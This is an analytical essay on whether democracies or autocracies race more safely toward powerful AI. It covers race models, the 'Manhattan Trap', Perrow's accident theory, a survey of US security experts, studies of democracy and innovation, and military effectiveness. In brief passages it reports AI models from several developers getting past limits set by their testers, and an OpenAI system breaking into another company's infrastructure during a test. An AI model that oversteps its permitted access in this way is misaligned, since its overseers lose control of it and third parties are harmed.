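A government that thinks its rival is three months behind in AI must choose between keeping that lead and using the time to test a new system. Democratic and authoritarian leaders face much the same choice, so people who hold that rivalry and secrecy matter more than regime type expect both to cut corners when the race is close. They also expect secret work to be less safe under any government, because the people who would object to a hazard never hear of it. The United States at Hanford and the Soviet Union at Mayak both made plutonium in secret, and both badly contaminated the surrounding land.

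### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of rivalry mathematically. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

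The smaller the capability spread, μ, the more easily a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking more risk. When μ is large, the teams probably differ so much in skill that dropping a few precautions will seldom change who wins.

The model also includes a measure of enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

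Suppose two teams are competing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are in identical positions, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time.

To find s, consider a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains the team se. The expected benefit of cutting the corner is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster has gone up by ε, which costs it ε/2. The teams are in equilibrium, with neither able to do better by changing only its own choice, when the benefit equals the cost:

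se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/2e

If μ/2e is more than 1, s is 1. With n teams, n replaces the 2. The table gives results for two teams and μ = 1, including the risk when the teams know more about each other.

| Enmity (e) | Safety level, no capabilities known | Chance of disaster, no capabilities known | Chance of disaster, each team knows only its own | Chance of disaster, both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
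| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster. If five teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%.

These formulas have no term for elections, courts or a free press. Two democracies that each saw the other's success as a disaster would choose a safety level of 0.5, as two dictatorships would. A democracy and a dictatorship with an enmity of only 0.5 would take every precaution. Regime type can change the result only by changing the number of teams, the capability spread, the enmity, or what the teams know.

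A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut safety to stay ahead. The model therefore gives the lowest risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This counts against the view that secrecy is dangerous, but the model covers only ignorance about who is ahead, not a government hiding hazards from its own inspectors. Secrecy between rivals can also increase risk. At enmities of 0.75 and 0.5, two teams that each know only their own capability run a higher risk than two teams that also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity.

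The exact percentages mean little, since real races differ from the model. Some safety work improves a product without slowing its development, and a team that comes second can still cause a disaster. The model also gives every team the same enmity, whereas one government may mind losing much less than another. If so, that government will probably take more precautions and lose, so its precautions will protect nobody.

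### Aggressive or autocratic

How much a government should mind losing the AI race depends on what the winner would do. Amodei thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible because China is an autocracy. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to him in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't by itself threaten anyone else. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI repression by their government. Foreigners should therefore ask whether a state is aggressive, meaning dangerous beyond its own borders.

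By that test, according to the magazine, the United States is the greater danger. The essay cites the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks, American help in overthrowing foreign governments, and the recent capture of Venezuela's president. It also argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look to another like preparations for attack, so the second state arms in response. An alliance of democracies that sought military superiority through AI could frighten China into the race that the alliance wanted to win.

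The distinction is a good one, but the essay applies it unevenly, leaving out Taiwan, which China has threatened to take by force. A state's past conduct is also only a rough guide to what it would do with a large advantage in AI, since some states may have behaved well abroad because they were too weak to do otherwise. The magazine's test is about war and coercion, so it has little bearing on loss of control. A country with no wish to attack or coerce its neighbours could still build an AI system that it couldn't stop. The test does suggest that enmity could be lower than talk of democracy and autocracy implies, and in the race model lower enmity makes everyone safer.

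### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. They argue that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, so that state should be a democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give this advantage and that governments know it, but argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

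If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals thought they might win. If they didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. Hiding the project would be very hard because it would need enormous data centres. If the rivals thought they might win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Chinese spies could also shrink the American lead by stealing the results, but preventing theft would make an attack more tempting.

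The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. One country could get far enough ahead to overpower all the others only if AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it.

Even if the United States avoided both war and loss of control of the AI, the small group running the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. A race would also require speed and secrecy, leaving Congress and the public little room to decide who controls the system and what it is used for. They conclude that an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

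They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine, so inspections and satellite monitoring wouldn't have to be perfect.

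That conclusion depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. If a government thought that winning alone would be worth 12, it would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer a deal. Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by citing the dangers of war, loss of control and a coup. Someone who thinks those dangers are small, or who expects a democracy's institutions to survive them, won't accept that value.

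The argument also applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and spreads between countries, nobody gets such an advantage, and a lead of a year or so needn't provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish pursuing a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence. Their paper is therefore a strong objection to a secret crash programme but a weaker one to the modest "buffer" that Amodei hopes to use for safety work.

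### Accidents under any government

Even a state with no rivals could lose control of a technology. In *Accidents, Normal*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some systems will have accidents no matter who runs them. Engineers add alarms and back-ups because any part of a system can fail, but these may not help if the system is complex, which for Perrow means that its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Ten parts make 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 parts make 4,950. The danger is greatest if the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly and rigidly for anyone to stop a failure from spreading.

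A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can cover for a sick lecturer. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls the accidents that result from this combination "normal" because they are inescapable in such a system, even if they are rare.

His theory came out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were accurate but misleading, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

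Teams of AI agents that use other software and each other's work at machine speed look both complex and tightly coupled. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot got past limits their testers had set. These cases show that neither American nor Chinese developers have solved the problem, though there are too few to show that such failures are equally common in both countries, and badly written test instructions may explain some of them.

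Perrow also describes a dilemma that affects democracies and autocracies differently. Tightly coupled systems need quick orders from someone at the top who can see the whole system, while complex systems need people on the spot to act on their own judgement, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. An autocracy that can halt any project with a single order has an advantage with tightly coupled systems, but its junior staff may be too frightened to act on their own in complex ones. Perrow developed his theory mostly from American cases, and in his experience the managers of risky systems generally lean too far towards central control.

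Perrow's theory gives less support to the idea that regime type is irrelevant than its name suggests, because he applies it only to a small minority of accidents. Most accidents happen because a part fails or someone makes a mistake that others could have prevented. Perrow includes the Chernobyl explosion and the chemical leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in this group. He blames such accidents on a mix of pressure to produce, investigators with an interest in blaming the operators, and companies that leave the public to suffer the consequences. Courts, a free press and independent inspectors could reduce all of these, although American inspectors once declared a West Virginia chemical plant very safe shortly before it had a leak. A race would also do its damage through pressure to produce, because rushed engineers make more small mistakes, which then have more chances to combine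 in a complex system.

Other researchers are more hopeful. From the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their practices, which include constant training and vigilance, learning from near misses as well as accidents, and imagining or simulating failures before they happen. If these practices work, safety depends largely on how an organisation behaves, and a well-run laboratory in either kind of state could achieve it. The paper leaves open whether such organisations are "more chimera than reality".

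The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces. Perrow reports that the high-reliability theory fared worse. Training was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to production pressure and the interests of rival groups within the forces. Perrow has a stake in the result, but the case is telling because it involves a democracy's most dangerous weapons at a time of intense rivalry and secrecy. High-reliability practices are also harder to apply to AI. A carrier crew can practise the same landing thousands of times, but an AI developer in a race replaces its system every few months, and lessons from the old system may not apply to the new one.

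### How regime type could still matter

Someone who thinks regime type matters can accept the race model and argue that regime type affects its inputs, such as enmity. Americans would probably mind a Canadian lead in AI much less than a Chinese one, partly because of how Canada is governed.

Enmity also depends on how much a government fears disaster, because enmity in the model is how bad a rival's success would be relative to a disaster. Suppose two governments each think the other's success would be three-quarters as bad as a disaster, so e = 0.75. If both came to see a disaster as one and a half times as bad as before, and their views of each other didn't change, e would fall to 0.5. If neither knew its own or the other's capabilities, their safety level would then rise from 0.67 to 1. So if voters, or a ruling party's fear for its own survival, make governments fear disaster more, regime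 type could matter a great deal even though it isn't in the formula.

According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, observed that autocracies and military organisations judge risks by the welfare of the regime, while democracies also give weight to the harm done to each individual. But the paper argues that the United States is moving towards the autocratic way of judging risk because it believes it is in an arms race with China. If so, democracies may lose their concern for individual harm during a rivalry, when it is most needed.

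Regime type could affect secrecy too. Leaks, congressional hearings and a free press make it harder for a democracy to hide an AI project, and so easier for a rival to check that it is keeping an agreement. But a democracy can still hide one from the public, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, although Soviet spies learned about it.

Finally, a comfortable democratic lead may relieve the pressure to race, and the model gives this some support. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.6. At e = 0.5, any lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

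But a dictatorship with the same lead would get the same relief. The model therefore supports having someone well ahead, but preferring that it be a democracy requires another reason, such as fear of what an autocracy would do if it won. The formula also takes the lead as given, so it leaves out that trying to widen it could make everyone race faster.

### What American national security experts think

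If democracies are more cautious than autocracies, national security professionals in the leading democracy should be able to recognise a dangerous technology and slow it down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed such people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All the respondents were in the United States, and 87% worked or had worked for its government. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and other participants, so people who already worry about AI are probably over-represented. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

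The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35% said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

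The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, calls them "a majority of national security experts", but they were fewer than a third of all respondents. Nine of the 34 put the risk and their limit in the same range, so 25 put the risk above their limit and 22 put it below. The press release also says that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave.

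Even on the more careful reading, many experienced officials think their country is running a risk it shouldn't. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend). If rivalry drives risk-taking, we would expect a democracy to take this position. Among the respondents, 54% also thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while only 7% thought it would reduce it.

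The survey is weaker evidence against democracies being cautious than this suggests, because its respondents weren't pressing for a halt. 38% wanted an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. No one put the same questions to Chinese officials, so the survey can't show whether they are more or less worried, or whether their government is more likely to listen.

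The respondents might also answer differently now. Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before news emerged that an OpenAI system had broken into another company's infrastructure during a test. Within weeks, members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

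## Do democracies innovate more?

Whoever builds the most advanced AI first will make many of the early decisions about how carefully to test it, so it matters whether democracies or autocracies are better at invention. The size of the lead also matters if, as Anthropic and Amodei argue, developers need a lead to have time for safety work. And if free criticism makes researchers more productive, it may lead to more safety research as well as better products.

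The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and others are free to point out the mistakes in them. In his view, a government that censors its critics and plans the economy from the centre protects bad ideas, including its own. Economists use the term "Popper hypothesis" for the claim that democracy promotes innovation for this reason. An autocrat may also hold back innovation by seizing a successful company or blocking a technology that would enrich his rivals. But he can put large amounts of money and talent into one field for years without persuading a legislature, as the Soviet Union did with aerospace.

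### Tests across countries

Democracies produce more patents than autocracies on average, but they are also richer and better educated. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) therefore compared the change in patenting in countries that became democracies with the change over the same years in countries that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Across 156 countries between 1964 and 2010, they found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or how original they were.

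Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion, that democracy increased innovation. They used data on patent and trademark applications in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017, and a statistical technique meant to separate democracy's effect on innovation from any effect of innovation on democracy. The size of the increase depended on factors such as economic development and trade.

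Seo and Lee (2024), in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?*, argue that Gao and colleagues' statistical model is unsuitable for counts, which are whole numbers and often zero. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for including applications by foreigners, who often file in a country because they want to sell there, so a country with a large market may look more inventive than it is. Their own study covered 101 countries from 1997 to 2018 and counted patents granted by the US patent office, which applies the same standard to everyone. They found a positive effect with three different measures of democracy.

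The size of the effect depends on the comparison. With wealth, population, trade and research spending held constant, Seo and Lee's simplest equation implies that a democracy gets about 90% more patents than an autocracy. A regression designed for counts lowers the estimate to 47%. When they also compare each country only with itself at other times, it falls to 6%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from lasting differences between countries, such as their history or the quality of their universities, which is close to what Gao and colleagues found.

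Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, suspected that democracy affects innovation indirectly. They tested two possible routes in 121 countries between 2000 and 2010: market-friendly institutions, such as secure property rights, and the free flow of information, which they measured with an index of press freedom. Only the information route made a noticeable difference. A country that moved from -6 to 6 on the Polity scale would gain about 6% more patents through that route. But the rest of democracy's effect was negative and several times as large, so their estimates imply that the same move would reduce patents by roughly 29% overall. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

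Seo and Lee also used the Polity scale in one version of their analysis, in which the same move would increase patents by about 35%. Both studies counted patents from the US office and compared each country with itself over time. If two reasonable studies can find effects in opposite directions, either the effect is small or the data aren't good enough to measure it.

Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues (2025), in *Economic consequences of democratic backsliding*, studied American states where democracy weakened between 2000 and 2023, for instance because politicians made voting harder or redrew electoral districts to their own advantage. Business research spending and patenting shrank substantially in those states, although income per head did not systematically fall. The comparison is cleaner than one between countries because the states share a currency, a federal government and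 a patent office. But companies can move their laboratories from one state to another, so the country as a whole may have lost much less.

### What patents miss

Most researchers measure innovation by counting patents because patent offices keep good records. Tayebi (2021), in *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?*, explains why this is a poor measure. Inventors don't patent all their ideas. Applying is expensive, which discourages inventors in poor countries, and patents mostly cover science and engineering. A simple count also gives a trivial patent the same weight as a breakthrough.

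These problems are especially serious in AI. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM and Microsoft frequently hold the top two places in the branches of American AI patenting. Yet IBM is not among the companies that build the most advanced models. Developers keep many of their best methods secret and publish others as papers. It is also hard to tell which patents are about AI. Fang and colleagues found that only about 40% of the patents the US patent office's software labelled as AI were about AI, and that the software missed more than 60% of the true ones. Of the patents their own classifier labels as AI, 97% are correctly labelled, and it finds 91% of the true ones.

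Patents are probably an even worse measure of safety research. A company can profit from keeping a product's design to itself, but a discovery that models behave differently during tests is most useful when widely shared. Academic papers are a better measure. Tayebi studied citations to papers from 129 countries between 1996 and 2017, and found that becoming a democracy increased citations per paper in the social sciences and business. The effect in other fields was unclear, and there was no effect on patents. Tayebi's explanation is that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress research that could call their competence into question.

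Some AI safety research is ordinary engineering, which an autocrat would have no reason to suppress. But some of it could embarrass a government, for instance by showing that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that the regulator's tests don't work. If Tayebi is right, an autocracy might do well at the engineering and badly at the rest.

Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2023) studied academic freedom rather than democracy itself in *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation*. In 157 countries between 1900 and 2015, more academic freedom was associated with more patents and more citations per patent. Together with Yoon and colleagues' result on press freedom, this suggests that the freedom to find and share information helps innovation more than elections do. None of these researchers counted safety papers, so the claim that open societies produce more safety research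 is still an inference.

### Innovation under tight control

China is the obvious problem for the Popper hypothesis. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which rulers stifle innovation if they keep tight control but risk being overthrown if they loosen it. Jennifer Lind, also a political scientist, argues in Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) that China escaped this dilemma. The Party invested heavily in education, let scientists travel and join international research networks, and tolerated private companies and strong universities under its supervision. Its censors slow access to unwelcome information or bury it under other material, rather than banning all of it. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

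Lind's account is partly consistent with Popper's, because he also thought innovation needed the freedoms she lists. China seems to have given these freedoms to scientists and entrepreneurs while denying them to political critics. It is also easier to call an autocracy smart once it has succeeded, so Lind's theory would be more convincing if it had predicted which autocracies would innovate.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI-tocracy* that repression can encourage innovation in AI. They studied facial recognition in China, using a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

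When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder, on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people gather but presumably not what the police want to buy. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

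The police bought the most AI where they had the most trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by looking at how places responded to weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A similar increase in AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

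The study's findings on unrest depend most on news reports being complete. If censors were strictest in places with the most surveillance, unrest there would seem to fall even if it hadn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

They then identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and counted the software that each registered before and after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, these companies had produced about ten more programs than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies with police contracts were also about three times as likely to begin exporting as companies that won contracts from other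 public bodies in similar areas. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

A police contract brings a company money and can also bring data. One contract in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang called for a system to cover at least 30 million people. A company that learns to recognise faces on that scale can apply what it learns to commercial products.

Facial recognition is a favourable case for this argument, because the police badly want it and the state has the data to train it. A company building a large language model mostly needs text and computing power, and the police can't supply much of either. Beraja and colleagues say the new programs are mostly small advances, and that they could not tell whether the contracts drew effort away from other kinds of AI. They also point out that democratic governments support innovation by buying technology, and that American military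 research led to the internet. So the study shows an autocracy can be good at a kind of AI that serves its interests, and this kind also makes misuse by the state easier.

### How good is Chinese research?

One reply to Lind is that Chinese officials reward inventors for filing patents, so patent counts are a poor measure of quality. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* with almost 14 million Chinese patent publications, concentrating on technologies that the Pentagon considers critical, including AI. Using four text-based measures of quality, they found no decline relative to American patents as the number of Chinese patents grew. For example, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* that the share of Chinese patents containing language associated with disruptive technologies rose from under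 2% in the early 1990s to 16% by 2022, compared with about 20% in the United States.

Private firms filed more than half of these patents, universities 27%, and state-owned companies and the government only 4%, according to *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag, 2026). Fewer than one in ten of the patents involved an inventor who had trained or worked in the United States. *Sputnik Moments* (Lerner et al., 2025), an earlier presentation of the research, also showed that patenting tracked the output of leading scientific articles more closely in China than in the United States.

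Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov that few Chinese university patents lead to commercial products and that few inventors file them abroad. A patent's text can show that its writer knows the latest research, but not that the invention works or that anyone wants it.

Fang and colleagues found that China's patent office has granted more AI patents a year than its American counterpart since 2020. In 2023 it granted 183,302, compared with 48,197 by the American office. Stock markets in both countries value AI patents more highly than other patents, which suggests that Chinese companies aren't filing them only to collect subsidies. But Chinese AI patents cite American ones much more than American patents cite Chinese ones. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, reports that citations between the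 two countries have become more frequent since 2005.

China may be innovating so well partly because other countries publish so much. Lerner and colleagues' finding that few Chinese inventors have American experience doesn't contradict this, because an engineer in Hangzhou can read an American patent or paper without leaving home. If China does rely on foreign research, its success close behind the leader is weak evidence of how well it would innovate in the lead, where it would have fewer foreign discoveries to build on. That reliance would also be a reason to doubt that any American lead can be long, since the openness that helps American researchers helps their rivals too.

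### The American lead in December 2026

The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though the best open-weight models are Chinese. The leading American developers have stronger unreleased models, which makes the exact gap hard to measure from outside.

The gap in computing power is larger. The research group Epoch AI found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

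Export controls cause much of that shortage. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them, and the same restrictions would hold back a democratic China. Regime type still plays an indirect part, because Washington would probably not have imposed such strict controls on a friendly democracy. But that effect comes from alliances and rivalry rather than from free criticism making people more inventive.

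Money explains some of the rest. American AI companies attracted more than twenty times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, although China's total spending on research and development passed America's in 2024, at $1.03 trillion to $1.01 trillion, according to Osmonbekov. Regime type may affect private investment, since people who watched the Party wreck the tutoring industry have reason to be nervous about Chinese technology companies. Elected governments can damage research too. The Trump administration has cut or frozen more than $3 billion in American science funding since 2025, though courts have reversed some of the cuts.

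The United States is the only rich democracy ahead of China in AI, although Google does some of its AI research in London. The United States is unusual among democracies in its size, capital markets and technology companies, and these seem to explain its lead better than democracy does.

Democracy could still have contributed to the present lead. If it increases research output by 6%, the smallest of Seo and Lee's estimates, it would add about three weeks of research a year, or seven months over a decade, which is roughly the size of that lead. But the gains would build up like this only if discoveries stayed in the country that made them, and the citations show that they don't. On Yoon and colleagues' overall estimate, democracy would be a disadvantage.

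The part of the lead that comes from export controls may not last. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. It compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported similar goods just outside the rule. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49% and their patenting by 41%. Advanced chips are probably much harder to replace than most of the goods on that list, and more research spending doesn't mean the companies made up for what they had lost. But if Chinese chipmakers respond in the same way, the controls will give the United States a lead for some years while also helping China build a chip industry that eventually closes the gap.

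## Do democracies fight more effectively?

Since the early 1990s, political scientists have debated whether democracies are better at war than autocracies. Those who think they are argue that leaders who can lose office take fewer reckless gambles and hear more honest advice. The debate is relevant to AI mainly because much of the case for trusting democracies with AI depends on the same two claims.

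*Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002) argues that democracies fight well, contrary to what many people have assumed. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early America, thought democratic governments inferior in foreign affairs, and the Union general William Sherman doubted that a democracy could impose enough discipline to make an army more than a mob. By Reiter and Stam's count, democracies have won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. According to *Demokratien und militärische Effektivität* (Minkwitz, 2005), a German review of the debate, Reiter and Stam found that democracies won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which another state attacked them. Attackers of all kinds won about 60% of the wars they started.

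### Choosing wars and fighting them

Reiter and Stam explain the 93% mostly by careful choice of wars. An elected leader who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office too, while an autocrat can use repression to survive a defeat and so can risk a war with poor odds and a tempting prize. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, adds that democratic leaders have better information. A free press and open debate expose bad forecasts, and officers promoted on merit can give a president unwelcome advice without fearing punishment.

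If democratic leaders chose their wars more carefully, that alone could produce a gap of this size, even between equally good armies. Suppose two countries each have ten chances to start a war, five with a 90% chance of victory and five with a 30% chance. The democracy starts only the five promising wars and wins 90% of them on average. The autocracy starts all ten and wins 60%.

Reiter and Stam think democratic soldiers also fight better, because a society that values individual rights produces soldiers who act on their own initiative and officers who lead well. This could help explain why democracies usually win when another state attacks them, although a threatened state can also choose to give in rather than fight. Reiter and Stam tested and rejected the popular explanations that democracies win because they are richer or because other democracies come to their rescue.

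### Recounting the wars

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argues that many of these wars are unfair tests. For example, one influential count treats the Second World War as a single democratic victory, but Desch divides it into three wars and accepts only the first as a fair test. That was the war of May and June 1940, when Germany beat Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, although the two sides were about equally strong. In the European war that began in June 1941, the Soviet Union did most of the fighting, and Germany suffered about 75% of its casualties on the eastern front. In the Pacific, the Allies made 13 times as much iron and steel as Japan and had ten times the population.

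He applies similar rules to the other wars. He excludes those in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on two of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population. He also excludes wars in which a non-democratic ally supplied most of the winners' strength or one side had far more at stake. Only 21 of his 75 wars remain.

| Which wars count | Number of wars | Won by the democracy, or the more democratic side | Share won |
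|---|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a clear democracy, without draws | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Wars between a more and a less democratic side, without draws | 51 | 36 | 71% |
| Desch's fair tests, clear democracies only | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Desch's fair tests, more against less democratic | 21 | 12 | 57% |

If each war were a coin toss, the chance of democracies winning at least 23 of 28 would be about 1 in 2,200. The chance of the more democratic side winning at least 12 of 21 would be about 1 in 3, so the result in the last row could easily be luck.

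But Desch's recount doesn't show that democracies had no advantage. He also ran two simple regressions without controls. On Reiter and Stam's 197 cases, the coefficient for democracy was 0.036. After he corrected the data and kept only 34 fair cases, it was still 0.036. The margin of error more than doubled because he had dropped most of the cases, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

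The rule against mismatches also suits one of Reiter and Stam's explanations better than the other. It makes sense to leave out wars that any army would have won when testing whether democratic soldiers fight better, but not when testing whether democratic leaders choose their wars carefully, because a careful leader would pick exactly those wars.

Desch's other objections are harder to answer. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56% of the cases involving the most democratic states, and 75% of those states' victories, so the pattern may reflect something particular to them. Britain has won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648 (81%), though it was not a democracy for much of that time. France, which had similar neighbours but was harder to defend, won 18 of 31 (58%). Desch suggests that wealth, good schools, secure borders and strong allies help a country both to become a democracy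 and to win wars. If so, these are confounders, as wealth was for innovation. He also points out that highly authoritarian states often win too, and that the states in between do worst, perhaps because they are unstable.

The results also depend on how draws are treated. Reiter and Stam count Israel's 1969–70 war with Egypt and its 1982 war in Lebanon as victories, but Desch says most analysts regard both as draws. The table's first row leaves out three draws, and counting them as wars that democracies failed to win would lower the 82% to 74%. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, re-ran the statistics with draws included and with states that joined a war late grouped separately. Democracies were still somewhat more likely to win, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant, whether they started the war or were attacked.

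Vietnam, one of the draws Downes adds, is a problem for the idea that democracies choose their wars carefully. Lyndon Johnson's officials knew that escalation was likely to bring a long and costly stalemate, but he escalated anyway. According to Downes, Johnson feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash at home and wreck his social programmes. Electoral pressure, which is supposed to keep democracies out of bad wars, therefore helped cause the escalation.

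Reiter accepts that Vietnam may be an exception, and he and Stam have published replies to both critics. He also objects to counting some Israeli victories as draws because they brought few lasting benefits. By that standard, Germany's conquests of Poland and France in the Second World War would count as defeats, so the recount would take victories away from autocracies too. Reiter is right that the standard must apply to every state. But if the answer depends on how scholars classify a few wars, democracies' advantage is probably modest, whatever its cause.

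### Battles

There are far more battles than wars, and an army can win battles even if its government loses the war. Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* uses data on 381 battles since 1900, 223 of which had enough information for the main analysis. It measures success by the number of soldiers the attacker lost for each one the defender lost.

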